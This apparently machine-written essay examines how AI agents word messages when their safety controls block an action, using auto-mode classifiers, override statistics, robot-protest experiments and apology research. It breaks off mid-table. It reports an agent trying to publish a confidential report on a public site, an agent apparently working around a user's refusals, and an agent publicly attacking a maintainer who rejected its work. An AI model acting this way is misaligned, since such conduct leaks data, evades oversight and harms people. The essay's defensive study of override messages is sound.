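# How an AI should express being blocked by its own safety controls

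## What it means for an AI's action to be blocked

AI systems built on large language models now answer questions and also act as agents, running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money on a user's behalf. Developers add safety controls to these systems. A safety control is anything that can stop an AI system's action or answer, such as a second model that reviews each action, a permission rule written by the user or an employer, or the model's own training to refuse certain requests. A block occurs when a control stops an action or answer, and the user often hears about it from the AI system itself.

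The user can then accept the block or lift it, and the system's message may be most of what they have to go on. The message could sound annoyed, apologise, state only that the action was blocked, or explain why. The open questions are whether the wording changes how often people lift blocks and whether they lift the right ones. No published experiment seems to have varied the emotion an AI displays about a block and counted what users did next. The evidence has to come from studies of similar cases, and it matters a good deal which kind of event each study measured.

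### Refusals, outside controls and approval prompts

Three different events look much the same to a user: the work stops and some text appears.

In a refusal, the same model declines the request and writes the message saying so. For example, when someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, it replies that it won't help. The control is the model's training.

An outside control is software, separate from the model, that intercepts a command after the model issues it but before it runs. The control may be a reviewing model, a fixed rule such as "never push to this server", or a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. When the model tells the user about the block, it is describing a decision that it did not make and may know little about.

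An approval prompt shows the user a proposed command and lets them decide whether to run it. No control has yet found anything wrong with the command, so a user who clicks "yes" isn't overruling a block. If the user clicks "no", they are acting as the control.

Product messages do little to distinguish these cases. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down computing environments, lists the refusal messages that appeared in Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent. With the models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, the message was a general one about usage policy. With Claude Fable 5, the message named safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous content. The paper counts both as refusals, and both ended the task immediately, although only the second message pointed to an outside control.

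Claude Code also stops an action when its reviewer returns no usable answer, for instance because the check timed out, but it then shows a different message. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, treats time-outs separately too. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex tells the agent that a time-out alone does not prove an action unsafe. A user who approves an action after a time-out is not overruling any judgement of it.

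### One block from start to finish

In manual mode, Claude Code asks its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the commands instead. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to new terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company, used here as the running example. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The fallback need not have been malicious, since the task was to put the report where other people could access it, and a public site does that.

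Before asking the user about a proposed command, Claude Code first compares it with the user's written rules, which can allow it, forbid it or force a prompt. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages of review. A fast yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. On Anthropic's internal traffic, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%.

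If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a denial in place of the command's output. The denial comes with an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer path instead of a way around it. The agent also receives a reason, but in most sessions this is only the name of the rule the classifier matched.

Meanwhile the user sees a short notice, which for a case like the report would read something like "bash denied by auto mode · [Data Exfiltration]". Bash is the program that runs commands, and data exfiltration means sending data where it does not belong. Anthropic also provides a menu of recent denials, from which the user can tell the agent to try again. The user may therefore see both the product's fixed notice and a message from the model about the same block. Only the model's message can express frustration or regret or offer an explanation, and the model often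 writes it knowing little more than the rule's name and what happened in the session.

In many cases a blocked agent doesn't need to write anything, because it finds another way to proceed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing model, which denied 7. After 4 of those denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. On these numbers, users rarely receive a message they have to act on, perhaps three times in ten thousand actions.

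Users cannot always tell whether an agent has found a safer route after they refuse a request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about permission decisions. One interviewee had turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way round the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee could not tell. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach, which most products do not. In the running example, using a second public website would comply with "don't use that website" but not with "don't let this report leave the company".

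Claude Code pauses auto mode when the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row or twenty times in one session. The user then gets manual approval prompts again, and auto mode resumes if they approve the prompted action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action does not run and the agent continues without it. The interactive fallback combines two of the events above, since the user sees an approval prompt after repeated blocks. Someone who clicks "yes" from habit may be overriding the classifier's verdict without noticing that there was one.

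### Four messages for one block

Here are four messages, all invented, that Claude could write when auto mode stops it from publishing the report.

| Kind | Message |
|---|---|
| Frustrated | "Blocked again, right at the last step. This is maddening. The report is finished and I can't get it out." |
| Regretful | "I'm sorry. I tried to share your report and couldn't. I wish I had better news." |
| Neutral | "Auto mode blocked my last command. The report is not shared yet." |
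| Explanatory | "The upload to the internal drive failed, so I tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that, because anyone could have read it there." |

The frustrated and regretful messages contain a display, meaning words, sounds or gestures that present a system as having a feeling, whether or not it has one. The neutral and explanatory messages contain no display and differ only in what they tell the user.

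This message tells the user what they most need to know, which is what auto mode actually blocked. The user asked for an upload to an internal drive. From any of the other three messages, they would naturally suppose that auto mode had blocked that upload, and they would have good reason to think the block silly. Nothing in the frustrated message is false, yet a user who acts on it could publish a confidential report while believing they had unblocked a routine upload. The neutral message carries the same risk because, although its tone is calm, it also omits what was blocked.

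A message's tone and the information it gives can vary independently. The frustrated message could end "and all because anyone could have read it on that public site", which adds the reason but keeps the annoyance. An apology can also include the reason. Three tones, each with or without the reason, make six messages rather than four, and a frustrated message and an explanatory one differ in both tone and information.

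### When an override is right

An override is a user's decision to let a blocked action go ahead. The user can approve the action, loosen a rule, switch off the control or do the action themselves.

Whether overriding a block is a mistake depends on whether the block was correct. A block is correct if it stops something that should have been stopped, and mistaken if it stops something harmless that the user wanted. In the running example, the block is correct if the report contains unreleased business figures. If the report is the text of a press release that went out that morning, and the user would be glad to have it online, blocking the same command is a mistake and overriding the block is right.

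Often the control cannot tell these cases apart because it lacks the relevant fact. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this on a set of 84 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When Codex's reviewer had only the original request, it approved 77 and blocked 7. When it was given a statement of what the user had and had not authorised, it approved 22 and blocked 62. Such statements also reduced mistaken blocks. An override is one way for the user to supply the missing information after a block.

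Users run into mistaken blocks they cannot lift. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, found three episodes in which a control stopped a clearly authorised action and left the user no way to proceed. In a related case, a control rejected a user's consent to a review because the consent arrived through another task's output and not as direct input.

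A very accurate control can still produce mostly mistaken blocks when dangerous actions are rare. According to Anthropic's engineering account, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the classifier would then stop 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be mistaken. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about a third of blocks would be mistaken. Users who distrust blocks may therefore be drawing on experience.

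An override can also allow more than the user needs. A user who is tired of blocks on one harmless Python script can write a rule that allows every Python command, including ones that a control ought to stop. Both companies try to keep overrides narrow. In Codex, the user can approve one denied action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks. In Claude Code, a user can clear many blocks by stating their approval in the conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, to approve a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, they have to name the branch, because "You can force-push" is too general to clear the block.

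A stricter rule probably applies to the running example. The classifier's built-in rule on data exfiltration is unconditional, so the user cannot lift the block by stating their intent. To publish the report anyway, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This makes a careless override less likely, but it also means that a user with a good reason to publish has to bypass the classifier. If they do so by turning off all permission checks, the rest of the session is unprotected.

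The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how good a message is. A more useful measure is the override gap, which is the share of mistaken blocks that users override minus the share of correct blocks that they override. The gap is 100 percentage points if users override every mistaken block and no correct ones, and zero if they override both kinds at the same rate. The figures below are invented to show how the measure works.

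| Message | Correct blocks overridden | Mistaken blocks overridden | Override gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Frustrated | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Informative | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

The frustrated message raises both rates by 15 points, so the gap between them doesn't change. Users are no better at telling the two kinds of block apart, and more harmful actions go ahead. The informative message moves the rates in opposite directions, as one would hope from a message that helps people judge.

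The gap between the override rates for correct and mistaken blocks can hide a change in harm, so it has to be reported with both rates and the mix of blocks. If 80 of 100 blocks are correct, users let through 16 harmful actions and 12 harmless ones under the neutral message, and 28 harmful and 15 harmless under the frustrated message. The frustrated message therefore adds 12 harmful actions and 3 harmless ones. If 80 of the blocks are mistaken instead, it adds 3 harmful actions and 12 harmless ones. Whether that trade is worth making depends on the actions, since a leaked report cannot be recalled, while a delayed one usually sets someone back by an afternoon.

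### How readily people approve

Most figures on how people treat these decisions come from approval prompts, which appear before any control has blocked or allowed the action. They describe the habits users bring to a block, but don't measure how often users override one.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but only 61% of the plans it presents. Most commands are routine and safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

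These people were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that takes people out of the loop. Still, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before it showed vigilance. The decline over a session also fits what practitioners report about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", one interviewee said. Others described approving without much thought when a deadline was close. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a long run of approvals as a preference, because it may only reflect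 tiredness or hurry.

Of the same practitioners, 76.6% say they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt these self-reports. Of the 203 developers it surveyed, 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully review the code that an agent writes. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This association held after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, so knowing that agents can do damage does not seem to be enough to make people review their actions closely.

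The same users may reject so many plans because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, which gives them something to judge. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, a form that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ranks among the least informative. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, line-by-line displays of what has changed, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action without close review. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% of plans that users reject cannot all count as vigilance against danger.

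When a control such as a permission prompt gets in the way often enough, a large share of users remove it entirely instead of judging case by case. This bears directly on overrides. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. Of all active users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. The broadest of these rules don't apply in auto mode. At some point, 62% had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues likewise found a sizable minority of internal users who let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

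*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to measuring an override gap. In the study, 113 people who do not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the excessive ones, a gap of 54 points. Approval of the excessive actions varied widely, from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for posting publicly that the user was travelling. People were evidently judging consequences when the prompt stated them plainly, and they liked publication least.

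In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and passed on to the person only those it would not approve itself, which is closer to a block. People approved 46% of the same excessive actions, no fewer than in the group without a screen. The prompts described each action in the same words in both groups, so the descriptions did not show that a reviewer had held an action back.

A block ought to make people more careful than these prompts do. It means a safety control has already decided against the action, and lifting it usually takes more than one keystroke. Blocks are also much rarer, so users have less chance to get used to overriding them. At the payroll company Gusto, about one Claude Code session in ten includes a denial, while a session in manual mode can produce dozens of prompts. On the other hand, a blocked user has a stalled task and may remember that the last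 few blocks were mistaken, which could make them less careful. The companies are in the best position to measure which effect is stronger. OpenAI monitors how often users override Codex's reviewer, but it has not published the rate.

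## Displays of frustration and distress

A display of frustration presents a system as annoyed by an obstacle, and a display of distress presents it as suffering or afraid. A protest is an objection to something a person has ordered or is about to do. It can be emotional ("Please, no!") or calm ("I have only just built that"). A plain report that a task failed, such as "The upload failed twice and the report is not shared yet", is none of these. It gives bad news without presenting the system as having a feeling.

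One message can both display frustration and give information. In the frustrated message from the running example, "This is maddening" displays frustration, while the user also learns from "Blocked again" that there were earlier blocks. That may be worth knowing, since several mistaken blocks in a row are a reason to examine the rule that caused them.

The closest experiments come from robotics, where researchers had machines plead with people who were about to do something to the machines. These experiments tested distress and protest rather than frustration, and in nearly all of them the machine was in the room with the person.

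### A robot that pleads for its tower

Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, tested whether a robot could talk a person out of an order. Students at Tufts University gave spoken commands to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which could knock down three towers of aluminium cans. They read instructions saying that toppling one tower was enough, but that toppling more would test the robot better. Before the task began, the robot put the last can on the red tower while the student watched. It then raised its arms and said that the tower had taken a long time to build and that it was very proud of it. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot throughout.

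In the version without protest, the robot knocked down whichever tower the student named. In the protest version it resisted when the student named the red tower, and the resistance grew with each order:

- At the first order, the robot said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
- At the second, it said that it had worked really hard on it.
- At the third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made a sobbing noise.
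- At the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and it sobbed again around the moment when the tower fell.

All ten students in the group without protest toppled the red tower, compared with six of the ten in the protest group. Eight students in the protest group sent the robot to a different tower at some point after it protested, and the other two had left the red tower until last. The protest group was also much less comfortable giving the order, rating their comfort at 5.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 8.5 in the other group.

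This is thin evidence. Four students spared the tower, all of them in the protest group. If the protest had no effect, random assignment would put all four there about 4.3% of the time, which is the p-value Briggs and Scheutz report. That figure is one-sided, meaning it includes only differences in the direction they had predicted. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 8.7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If one more student in the protest group had toppled the tower, even the one-sided figure would have been 10.5%.

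In two further experiments in the same paper, every participant heard a protest, so there was no comparison group. Five or six of the 13 students in the second experiment toppled the tower (the paper gives both numbers). In the third, 14 students watched one robot build the tower and then commanded another, which objected on the builder's behalf: "But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!" Seven of them toppled it. A protest on another robot's behalf may work about as well as one on the robot's own behalf, but groups this small could reveal only a very large difference.

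Two follow-ups are more relevant to software. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared the humanoid with an iRobot Create, a wheeled relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Nine of 13 students toppled the tower when the humanoid protested and 11 of 14 when the wheeled robot did, a difference well within chance. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) compared spoken protests with written ones, which appeared on a laptop screen after a beep, with a typed crying face in place of the sobs. Ten of 21 students toppled the tower when they read the protest and 13 of 21 when they heard it, but the difference was not significant. Briggs and colleagues conclude from a second statistical analysis that speech probably deters people slightly more, although in their own counts fewer students toppled the tower after a written protest.

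So a protest doesn't seem to need a human-like body or a voice. In the written condition, the robot also knelt on the floor with its head in its hands while the text appeared, so the condition still differed from a chat window. Of the six students who heard the protest and explained why they spared the tower, four mentioned the emotional display. Of the eleven who read it and gave a reason, ten mentioned the robot's reluctance and only one mentioned the crying posture. Students who read the protest seem to have responded more to what the robot appeared to want than to how it appeared to feel.

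| Study | Condition | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Briggs and Scheutz, first experiment | No protest | 0 of 10 |
| Same | Spoken protest | 4 of 10 |
| Second experiment | Spoken protest | 7 or 8 of 13 |
| Third experiment | Protest on behalf of another robot | 7 of 14 |
| Briggs and colleagues, on appearance | The same, humanoid robot | 4 of 13 |
| Same | The same, wheeled robot | 3 of 14 |
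| Briggs and colleagues, on writing | Spoken protest | 8 of 21 |
| Same | Written protest | 11 of 21 |

Across the three papers, 106 students met a protesting robot, and 44 or 45 of them spared the tower. Only ten students met a robot that didn't protest, and none of them spared it. If protest made no difference, the chance of that happening would be about 0.6%. This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment alone, although students weren't randomly assigned across the studies. Protest probably deters some people, but how many is much less certain, since nearly identical conditions (another robot's tower, a humanoid, a spoken protest) deterred half the students in one study and under a third in another.

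It is also unclear which part of the robot's behavior deterred students. The protesting robot showed distress, but it also withheld the action until the student had asked four times, so some students may simply have been accepting a refusal. One who spared the tower in the study of appearance gave a reason unrelated to pity: "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower". None of the three papers includes a robot that objected calmly, or one that cried but obeyed at once. In the first paper, students who went ahead reported about as much discomfort as those who held back. If distress worked by making people uncomfortable, those who held back would probably have reported more, though the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

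Some students tried to get what they wanted without upsetting the robot, or at least without another argument. One offered to help rebuild the tower. Another rebuilt a fallen yellow tower in front of the red one to try to make the robot walk through both.

### Robots that ask not to be switched off or shaken

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran a better-powered test, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* In it, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and added that it was afraid of being left in the dark.

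Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. When asked why, eight of the fourteen said they felt sorry for the robot, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Others gave reasons unrelated to the plea, saying they had been offered a free choice or were afraid of pressing something wrong.

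Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's earlier conversation with participants. With some it joked and talked about itself, and with others it was polite and businesslike. They expected the friendly robot to be harder to switch off, but the style of conversation made no significant difference to the decision. Among people who did switch the robot off, those who heard its plea after a businesslike session hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average against 6.2 after a friendly one. Hesitation times varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. The researchers attribute the longer hesitation to surprise at an emotional outburst from a robot that had been businesslike until then. A coding agent is also businesslike most of the time, so a sudden "this is maddening" might surprise users and make them hesitate.

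In an earlier experiment, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*) had people play Mastermind with an iCat, a desktop robot with an expressive face. The instructions warned that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told people to switch it off, the robot began to beg, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 people in the analysis still switched it off. They took longer when the robot had been clever and agreeable during the game (34.5 seconds) than when it had been neither (11.8 seconds). Because the robot begged in every condition, the study can't show whether begging added to the delay.

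The two experiments used different robots and different pleas, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast. Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's were told that they could. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant went to the maximum voltage, although many felt for the robot. Displays of distress seem to have much less effect when someone in charge wants the action carried out.

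In all these studies except Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research, people gave up almost nothing by sparing the machine. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a test from her research in which participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot, and the longer they shook it, the less of the task they had to do. Most were willing to shake a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so this shows only that some people will put up with a little boredom to avoid the sounds.

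*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found no such role for emotion. Two samples, of 429 and 677 people, read a description of a robot whose keeper either maintained it or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Readers thought the stabbed robot more capable of feeling pain. Half the descriptions presented the robot as able to detect and show emotions, but there was no evidence that this strengthened the effect. The study measured beliefs about the robot rather than willingness to hurt it, and the robot didn't cry out. Still, the samples were large, and participants encountered the robot through text, as most people do an AI agent.

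People also attack robots for fun. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that someone beheaded in Philadelphia in 2015, delivery robots that passers-by kicked over, and a driverless car that someone burned. The gentleness people show a crying Nao in a laboratory doesn't extend to machines in general.

### From a robot's distress to a blocked agent

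These experiments suggest an argument about blocks:

1. People tend to avoid doing what seems to distress a machine.
2. In the experiments, the apparent cause of the distress was the person's own order or action.
3. When an AI agent displays distress about a block, the apparent cause is the safety control.
4. So the same tendency would favour lifting the block.

If this is right, the effect that Briggs and Scheutz hoped to use for safety would undermine it. They wanted robots to show distress at unethical orders so that operators would reconsider, and they warned that the same displays could be used for bad ends. In the running example, the frustrated message "I can't get it out" suggests that auto mode is hurting the AI and that the user can make the hurt stop.

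People probably do tend to avoid distressing a machine, but in most of these experiments only a minority acted on that tendency. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, which has the most reliable numbers, seven in ten people who heard the robot's plea switched it off anyway. In nearly all of these studies, the participants were students with little at stake in the result.

The tower studies may not apply to a coding agent, because it has no body. Neither the robot's shape nor its voice made a detectable difference in those studies, which weakens the objection, but every student had a physical machine in front of them. An AI can display feeling through text alone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recalls the journalist who spent two hours in 2023 trying to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love for him. He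 kept trying to change the subject, so a vivid display can fail to sway the person who sees it, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one journalist working on a story.

Novelty is a more serious problem. Each robot experiment observed people in a single short session, often with a kind of machine they had never used, so surprise may explain some of the effect. Such responses can fade as a technology becomes ordinary. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people were polite to desktop computers, and from this they developed a theory that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and found no such effect. It suggests that newer technologies still produce the response but might stop doing so within a generation. At Gusto, where about one Claude Code session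 in ten includes a denial, a developer who starts two sessions a day would see one roughly every week. A complaint from the agent might be touching the first time, but by the tenth the developer would probably ignore it or look for a setting that turns it off.

The argument also omits a difference between the experiments and the case of a blocked agent. In the tower and switch-off experiments, people spared the machine by dropping an order or leaving a button alone, but a user who wants to relieve a blocked agent has to act, for example by approving the action or loosening a rule. If distress mainly makes people hesitate, it could leave more blocks in place, because a block remains if the user does nothing. Wieringa's boring task is the only result here in which people took on work to spare a machine. It is also the only one without published counts, which the university's account does not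 give.

Guilt may not carry over either. One of Horstmann's participants said he would have felt guilty about going against the robot's wishes, but when a classifier blocks a command, the user has done nothing to the agent. Wieringa and colleagues note that accidental harm doesn't raise people's estimate of a robot's mind the way deliberate harm does, and few people would regard a classifier as deliberately cruel. Guilt seems more likely when the user wrote the rule that stopped the agent, or when the message presents the user's refusal to lift the block as a further injury ("Please don't leave it like this").

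A display can also be about the blocked action instead of the control. Claude could write, "I'm worried about putting this report where anyone can read it", which presents the action as the cause of the distress. This is much closer to what the robots did, so the experiments would predict fewer overrides. But users would not necessarily be judging any better. If the report were the press release from that morning, the worry would discourage a sensible override. None of the robot experiments had a right answer for people to find, since toppling the cans and leaving them standing are both harmless. The experiments can therefore suggest whether a display encourages or discourages overrides, but not whether it widens or narrows the override gap.

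The largest difference is in what the person wants. Briggs and Scheutz doubted that many students would have spared the tower if they had been paid well to knock it down, and the results of Bartneck and colleagues are consistent with that doubt. In the laboratory, the robot's plea conflicted with the participant's task. After a block, a display usually favors what the user already wants, because the user asked for the work and would like it finished. The display then has much less resistance to overcome. It may persuade someone who was already inclined to click "approve", particularly when the override takes one click and the danger is hard to see. However, many of those people would have overridden the block anyway, which would make the display's effect small and difficult to measure. A user with a strong reason to protect the data, such as the person whose unreleased figures are in the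 report, would probably be harder to persuade.

The best guess from these points is that a message displaying distress about a block would modestly increase overrides, at least among people new to such messages. A shift as large as the 28 percentage points that Horstmann and colleagues found would be surprising among developers who use the same agent every day. The effect could also run in the other direction, since nobody has tested whether a machine's distress makes people act as readily as it makes them hold back.

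### Frustration and blame

The evidence on frustration is weaker still, because it comes from experiments on distress. A frustrated message such as "Blocked again, right at the last step" suggests that the control is getting in the way for no good reason, rather than appealing for sympathy as a distressed message does. A user who has just cleared two mistaken blocks will find that easy to believe, whether or not they feel anything for the agent. Frustration could therefore increase overrides even among people who would readily have switched off the pleading robot, by persuading them, perhaps wrongly, that the block is unjustified.

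Expressing frustration could also put people off. In the first tower paper, students who made the robot topple the red tower rated it more annoying than those who relented did (3.4 versus 1.6 on a nine-point scale). That doesn't show that annoyance made them press on, since they also sat through more of the protest. But an agent that complains at every obstacle may well make users impatient before it gains their support.

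A harder case is the coding agent that published an attack on a software project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the project, after the maintainer rejected its contribution. A person blocked the agent, and no safety control was involved. The attack also went beyond displaying frustration. A remark such as "this is maddening" leaves the decision to the reader, but a public attack harms the person who made the decision and may make them, or the next maintainer, more hesitant to refuse.

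The incident shows that an agent's response to a rejection can go well beyond an irritable sentence to its own user. It is little evidence of how users respond to blocks, because the maintainer was not the agent's user and the readers of the attack had no block to lift. Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents involving deployed agents and also found that, in some cases where agents worked with little supervision, they harmed people who had never used them. An experiment on override messages would miss such harm because it would only look at what the user did next.

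Complaining about a block can't shame a classifier into changing its verdict, but it can embarrass the people responsible for the block. Someone at the company chose to run auto mode, and someone may have written the rule that stopped the report from going out. If the agent tells its user that the rule is absurd, it is criticizing a colleague whom the user may be about to ask for an exception.

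## Apology, regret and neutral wording

An AI can criticise a safety control as much by apologising for a block as by complaining about it, though an apology seems more tactful. "I'm sorry, they won't let me share it" is polite to the user but still implies that somebody is being unreasonable. Whether an apology implies criticism depends on what the AI is apologising for.

### What an AI might be sorry about

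"I'm sorry this is holding you up" expresses sympathy for the inconvenience without admitting fault or implying that the block was right or wrong. Chatbots readily produce such sentences, even where they don't fit. In one exchange from *beyond bullshit*, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied, "I'm really sorry to hear that", as if someone else had given the answer.

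"I'm sorry, I tried to put your report on a public site" accepts blame. In the running example, Claude is at fault because it picked the public site on its own. Claude has to mention this to apologise for it, so the user also learns what auto mode blocked.

An agent that says "I'm sorry that auto mode won't let me share this" expresses regret that the rule exists. It disowns the control by implying that it is willing to share and that only the rule prevents it.

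It is odd for an agent to express regret about the rule that blocked it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, divides an apology into twelve components. The word "sorry" is only the cue, and other components include taking the blame, showing awareness of the harm, explaining what happened, expressing regret and offering a repair. In the paper's example, a café server checks a phone while carrying coffee and spills it over a customer's book. The server is the offender, the spill is the offence, and regret means wishing that the offence had not happened. An agent that says "I'm sorry that auto mode won't let me share this" expresses regret about the rule instead. That wording presents the control as the offender and the agent as a victim alongside the user.

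In the running example, the regretful message is, "I'm sorry. I tried to share your report and couldn't. I wish I had better news." It could carry any of these meanings. A user who assumes that auto mode blocked the internal upload will probably take it as sympathy or regret about the rule, and will have no reason to suspect that Claude did anything worth apologising for.

Researchers more often sort apologies by style. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines whether people prefer rote, empathic or explanatory apologies from a chatbot. The apologies are for the chatbot's own errors, namely made-up, mistaken or biased answers. When a safety control blocks an agent, the control causes the delay, while any fault may be the agent's, so even a sincere, well-written apology can be for the wrong thing.

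Harland and colleagues also say that apologies comfort the person harmed, show that the offender accepts a shared standard, and give information the person can use to work out what went wrong and how far to trust the offender in future. Comfort is equally welcome whether a block was correct or mistaken, so an apology meant to help users lift the right blocks has to do so mostly through the information it gives.

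### Neutral, brief and unexplained

People easily confuse a neutral message with a short or unexplained one, because the most familiar refusal ("I can't help with that") is all three.

The neutral message "The upload failed, so I tried a public site, which auto mode blocked" has 13 words. The regretful message above has 16 and gives the user much less information. Claude Code's own notice, "bash denied by auto mode · [Data Exfiltration]", is shorter than either and expresses no emotion. It also gives a reason of sorts, but only to readers who know the term "data exfiltration".

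Leaving out the apology does not make a message impartial. "What you asked for is unethical" expresses no emotion but contains a judgment of the user, and "this rule is far too broad" contains an equally unemotional judgment of the control. A message that leaves the decision to the user has to avoid both kinds of judgment.

These distinctions matter because several of the experiments below compare a bare refusal with a fuller one. If people dislike the bare refusal, it may be because it is short or gives no reason, so the result is weak evidence about neutral wording.

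### How models word their refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what models actually write. It classifies refusals using pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context.

Linguists who study pragmatics consider refusing socially risky because it threatens the other person's "face", the image of themselves that people present to others. Positive face is the desire to have that image valued, and negative face is the desire to act without interference. A refusal threatens both because it rejects what someone hoped for and stops them from going ahead. People usually soften a refusal by apologising, hedging or giving reasons first, which slightly damages their own face. Criticising the request instead protects the speaker's image but damages the listener's.

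A block by an outside control can be much less of a threat to the user than a refusal. If the user asks for an internal upload and auto mode stops Claude from using a public site, nobody has turned down the user's request, so politeness gives Claude little reason to apologise for the block itself. If the user had told Claude to publish on that site, the block would reject the user's own instruction, and a notice about data exfiltration might come across as an accusation.

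The taxonomy has three layers. The first, action, records whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. The second, rationale, records the reason the model gives for refusing. The third, realisation, records how the model words the refusal: whether it is explicit or implied, and whether it includes an apology, sympathy, disapproval or an offer of other help.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm, to each of 16 models. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the responses. It chose the same rationale as the researchers for 72 of the 77 refusals they had also coded by hand. The 16 models refused 77% of the time, and their rationales divided as follows. The sample wordings are invented.

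| Rationale | Share of refusals | Sample wording | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "That would hurt people, so I won't help." | The person who asked |
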